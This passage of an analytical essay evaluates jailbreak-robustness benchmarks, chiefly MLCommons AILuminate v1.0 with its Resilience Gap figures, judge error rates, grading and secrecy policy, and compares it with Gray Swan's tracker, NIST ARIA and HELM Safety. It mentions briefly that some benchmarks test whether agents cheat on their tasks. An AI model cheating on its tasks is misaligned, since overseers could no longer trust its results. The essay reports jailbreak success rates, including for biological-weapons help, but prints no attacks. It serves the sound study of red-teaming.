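Here are the results for six of the eleven harm categories. The rates are shares of unsafe responses over all eight models.

| Harm category | Without attack | Under attack | Resilience Gap, in points |
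|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.06% | 16.05% | 1.99 |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% | 8.60 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
| All eleven | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 |

The gaps differ mainly because the rates without an attack differ. The rates under attack for violent crimes and sexual content are one point apart, but their gaps differ by almost 18 points. Each category's rate without an attack also comes from only 192 responses (24 seeds on eight models), so the 1.56% for violent crimes is three unsafe responses.

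The overall gap of 7.57 points is much smaller than the 19.8 of version 0.5, but Maple and colleagues warn against reading this as progress, because the models, prompts, attacks and judge all changed. The three small models had an average gap of about 21 points, close to the earlier figure, so the five larger models must have averaged slightly below zero to bring the average over all eight down to 7.57. Adding or removing one small model would therefore change the overall figure noticeably.

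Version 1.0 also came about half a year later than planned, and without the hidden safety prompts that Goel and colleagues had announced. Its seeds came from the public practice set instead, and MLCommons has postponed the switch to a later version. MLCommons asks developers not to train on the practice set. Models that have been trained on it may look safer on the plain seeds than they are, which would make their Resilience Gap look larger.

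### Three models that did better under attack

Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 had negative gaps, and Maple and colleagues can't yet tell why.

Misreading the transformed prompts seems the least likely explanation. Small models should have more trouble than large ones with requests in an unusual form, yet the small models had the large positive gaps. Misreading may still explain part of the result for some attacks, such as those that encode the request.

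The judge's errors alone could produce a negative gap. Suppose a model never gives an unsafe response. It gives long answers to 60 of 100 plain prompts and refuses the rest in one line. Under attack, it gives only 10 long answers and refuses the rest. If the judge wrongly flags a fifth of the long answers and none of the refusals, the model's unsafe rate is 12% on plain prompts and 2% under attack. Its gap is −10 points, although every response was safe. The numbers are hypothetical, but the MLCommons judge does check for refusals first and treats clear ones as safe, and the team suspects that its errors vary with the length and format of the response.

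Applying the same attacks to harmless requests would help show whether a model is robust to them. A model that refuses a disguised request for a cake recipe is reacting to the disguise, and one that answers with nonsense has failed to interpret it. A model that gives the recipe but still refuses disguised harmful requests is probably robust to those attacks. Maple and colleagues say they may test for refusals of disguised harmless requests in future.

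A ranking by Resilience Gap would put these three models first, whatever the reason for their gaps. It would also favor models that are already unsafe without an attack. A model that goes from 20% unsafe to 17% under attack has a better gap than one that goes from 2% to 8%, but most people would rather use the second. MLCommons sensibly bases its grade on the rate under attack and reports the gap beside it.

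### What the judge's errors do to the grades

To check the judge, people labelled 859 responses. Nine reviewers labelled the first 40 and largely agreed on the final verdict, with a reliability of 0.88 out of 1. One person labelled the other 819. Compared with these labels, the judge passed 16.4% of unsafe responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe responses as unsafe. The second rate is partly deliberate, because the team considers a missed unsafe response worse than a false alarm. In version 0.5, the rates were 17.1% and 29.7%. The two versions used different sets of labelled responses, so the judge has not necessarily got worse, but there is no sign of the improvement MLCommons had planned.

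These error rates cannot hold for the benchmark as a whole. If the judge flagged 37.9% of all safe responses, even a model that gave only safe responses would score 37.9%, but the measured rates were 11.08% and 18.65%. The labelled responses must therefore have been harder to judge than those in the benchmark, perhaps because they included fewer plain refusals. They show that the judge often errs on difficult responses, but not how far off either published rate is. If the judge flagged just 11% of safe responses, false alarms alone could account for the entire rate measured without an attack.

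MLCommons uses grades to reduce the effect of some of this error. It divides each model's unsafe rate by that of a reference model, the second best of the small models on plain prompts. A model gets "Very Good" if its rate is below half the reference rate, "Good" from half to one and a half times, "Fair" up to three times, and "Poor" at three times or more. "Excellent" requires an unsafe rate of at most 0.1%.

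A judge that errs at the same rates on every model will still rank the models correctly, but the grades it gives them may be wrong. For example, it might catch 84% of unsafe responses and wrongly flag 10% of safe ones.

| | Reference model | Other model |
|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe responses | 2% | 8% |
| Unsafe responses the judge catches | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| Safe responses it wrongly flags | 9.8% | 9.2% |
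| Reported unsafe rate | 11.5% | 15.9% |

The other model is really four times as unsafe as the reference, so it should be graded "Poor". Its reported rate is only 1.4 times as high, so it is graded "Good". False alarms move all models towards the middle grades and prevent any model from being graded "Excellent". If the judge's errors also differ between models, even the ranking may be wrong. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that this may happen. They treat the absolute rates as imprecise but consider the judge stable enough for relative grades. The example suggests that the relative grades are less reliable than they assume, at least when true unsafe rates are low.

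The main shortage is paid human judgment. Version 1.0 produced around 23,000 responses under attack, if each seed went through each attack, and most of what is known about the judge comes from one person's labels. For TREC-8, by comparison, NIST's assessors made more than 86,000 judgments. MLCommons plans a larger and more thoroughly reviewed set of labels for version 1.1, which is probably the most useful thing it could spend money on.

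### What MLCommons publishes

| | Published | Kept for authorized reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Names, overall grades and Resilience Gaps | Each model's results by harm category and by attack category |
| Harm and attack categories | Results pooled over all models | Which attacks went with which seeds |
| Attacks | The categories they belong to | Their identities, prompts and code |
| Judge | Its stages, scoring rules and error rates | The models in it, their instructions and thresholds |
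| Responses | None | All responses and human labels |

The team treated every disclosure as irreversible and considered the worst realistic harm it could cause. For indiscriminate weapons, it expects never to publish anything more detailed than results pooled over all models, because an attacker could use results for each model to choose the most helpful one. For child sexual exploitation, child-safety experts advised that results for each model would be valuable to the organizations that respond to such abuse, so MLCommons expects to publish them later.

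For the other categories, the obstacle is accuracy. MLCommons has a rule against publishing a model's results by category without margins of error, which it can't yet calculate properly. Each model has only 24 plain prompts per category. If 3 of the 24 responses are unsafe, the measured rate is 12.5%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 31%, even before accounting for the judge's mistakes. Publishing such figures for named models would be unfair to the developers and of little use to anyone else.

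Developers got 14 days' notice. Since all eight models have downloadable weights, a developer could decline publication only if its license or terms of use prohibited benchmarking, and none did. This exception could matter more once MLCommons tests closed models, whose terms may forbid adversarial testing. A company with a weak model would then have a reason to keep such terms. Publishing a list of the models with missing results would remove much of the advantage of keeping them.

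In ordinary software security, researchers tell a company about a flaw in private and usually wait 30, 60 or 90 days before publishing. Goel and colleagues followed this practice and described their attacks privately to the models' owners. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that AI researchers still lack a safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks to companies, and a permanent organizer could provide one. Private disclosure helps less with open-weight models, because the developer can fix the next version but not the copies people have already downloaded.

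### Is this responsible, or just unverifiable?

MLCommons has a reasonable case for keeping its attacks secret. It tuned them by trying different settings and keeping those that succeeded most often, so its files contain working jailbreaks. Publishing them would help people misuse models that nobody can repair, and it would help developers train against the test. MLCommons still explains its scoring rules in detail and publishes unflattering error rates.

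The attacks all come from research papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions, so naming them would reveal less than it seems. Most of the danger comes from the finished prompts and the settings. Protecting the benchmark from developers is a better argument for withholding the names.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from settling the most important questions, such as why DeepSeek-V4-Pro's gap is negative, because they can't read its responses or try another judge on them. By October 2026, a member organization had reviewed the attack code under controlled access, which is useful but isn't an outside audit.

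One mistake shows how much readers have to take on trust. MLCommons excludes models that helped to create the attacks, because the attacks may suit them too well. Qwen 2.5 7B had helped to generate one attack and to choose the settings for others, yet it stayed in the test. Maple and colleagues noticed this after the responses had been collected. To their credit, they disclosed it and calculated that leaving out the affected attack would not change the model's grade. But readers could not have discovered the overlap themselves, and they cannot repeat the calculation.

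Independence is also a concern. Employees of Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and Microsoft helped write version 1.0, which tests two Google models, and working group members saw preliminary results before publication. The download rule limits what any of them could do to favour a model. In *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, MLCommons responds to concerns about conflicts of interest by citing its directors' legal duties, its open process and its use of several outside suppliers for prompts. It also sees "little to no long-term incentive" for cheating, but developers' behaviour on Chatbot Arena suggests that the short-term incentive is strong enough. The same page says that sponsors could choose to have their systems included in the first AILuminate results. This does not mean that they got better grades, but NIST never had to explain anything similar.

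MLCommons also controls what others may say about its tests through its *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines*, which prohibit anyone from publishing unofficial results. Like NIST's advertising rules, this stops a company from boasting about a score it calculated itself. But it also prevents a critic who ran the practice prompts and got a different score from publishing it as an AILuminate result, a restriction that TREC's public collections don't impose.

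It seems justified to keep the prompts and responses private and to withhold imprecise results, but not to rely on members to check the rest. An outside auditor could start with the three models that had negative gaps and publish only the judge's error rates on them, without releasing anything dangerous.

### A tracker run by a security company

Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker covers the closed models that MLCommons has so far left out. By December 2, 2026 it had 78 model reports and 17 benchmarks, which also test, for example, whether agents cheat on their tasks. The company's researchers write the benchmarks, run them and publish every result with the model's name. In the November reports, individual jailbreak attempts to get help with biological weapons succeeded 2.9% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% of the time on Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

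The tracker also stays more current because Gray Swan's contests keep supplying new attacks. In the latest contest, held from November 16 to 27, attempts succeeded 0.3% of the time against the most resistant of 24 models and 11.4% of the time against the least resistant. MLCommons took a year to get from its draft to its first full version, and it still tests only known attacks.

The tracker's weak point is its independence, because Gray Swan's customers include developers whose models it grades. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers them findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card", the document a developer publishes about a new model. The company can therefore work privately for a developer while publicly grading its models. It still has a reason to be strict, since a reputation for leniency would make its results worthless to other customers.

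The tracker has an independence policy, a way to report errors and a public log of changes. The December 2 entry mentions results for "Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Gray Swan Cygnet)", which appears to be a version of another company's model with Gray Swan's own technology. If so, Gray Swan is both organizer and contestant, much like the organizers who did well in their own shared tasks. This doesn't show that any score is wrong, but the test items are private here too, so outsiders have to rely on the company's word. The same is partly true of FAR.AI's leaderboard of four models, which *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* calls independent.

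### Governments and universities

NIST has tried something closer to TREC. In 2024 it announced ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), and outside teams submitted AI applications to a pilot round. The pilot tested the applications with set prompts, red teaming and trials with ordinary users. One task was to talk about television series without giving away the plot.

A harmless secret like this nearly removes the custody problem, because the organizer can publish every prompt and response. But developers train their models specifically to refuse help with weapons, not to protect plot twists, so a model could do well at one and badly at the other. Proxy tasks are therefore best for testing the method, such as measuring how often judges err, before anyone applies it to dangerous requests.

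National AI safety institutes have run joint tests through an international network. The first, in 2024, was a trial on a single open-weight model. A 2025 exercise tested two open-weight models in ten languages and covered five areas, including resistance to jailbreaks. Public money pays for these tests and the institutes sell no models, although a government may still care how its own country's companies rank. Institutes can also handle dangerous material more safely than most universities. But they chose the participants among themselves and changed the models and tasks from one exercise to the next, so the results do not form a series.

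Stanford University's HELM Safety is the most open of these efforts. It started in November 2024 with 24 models and five existing safety benchmarks, including HarmBench. Anyone can run its code, so outsiders can check far more than they can at MLCommons or Gray Swan. But HELM Safety inherits the faults of the benchmarks it collects, and developers can train on their public prompts.

### How close is any of them to an open campaign?

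| Organizer | Who pays | Ties to the developers | Who can take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLCommons | Sponsors | Their staff help to design the test | Anyone can join the working groups |
| Gray Swan | Customers and investors | Sells them testing and protection | Anyone can attack in the public contests |
| NIST's ARIA | US government | No commercial ones | Outside teams could enter the pilot |
| Joint institute tests | Governments | No commercial ones | The institutes |
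| HELM Safety | Research funding | Tests their models but sells them nothing | Anyone can rerun the code |

At TREC, an outside team can enter its own system, get a score under the same rules as everyone else, and later examine the judgments behind that score. None of the five offers all of this for jailbreaks. ARIA's pilot had the right form, but jailbreaks were only part of its subject, and it was a single pilot rather than a yearly campaign. MLCommons and Gray Swan were both clearly active in the last quarter of 2026. Of the two, only MLCommons has definitions that many organizations helped write, and only Gray Swan has thousands of outside attackers and a steady supply of new attacks.

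MLCommons seems the better starting point, since it would be easier to add participants to its process than to make Gray Swan independent of its customers. MLCommons already invites people to propose attacks, but it doesn't score contributors or compare them with each other. It could begin with judges, the weakest part of its process. Outside teams would submit judging programs, as teams once submitted spam filters. MLCommons would run the programs on its stored responses and publish each one's error rates, so no dangerous text would have to leave its servers.
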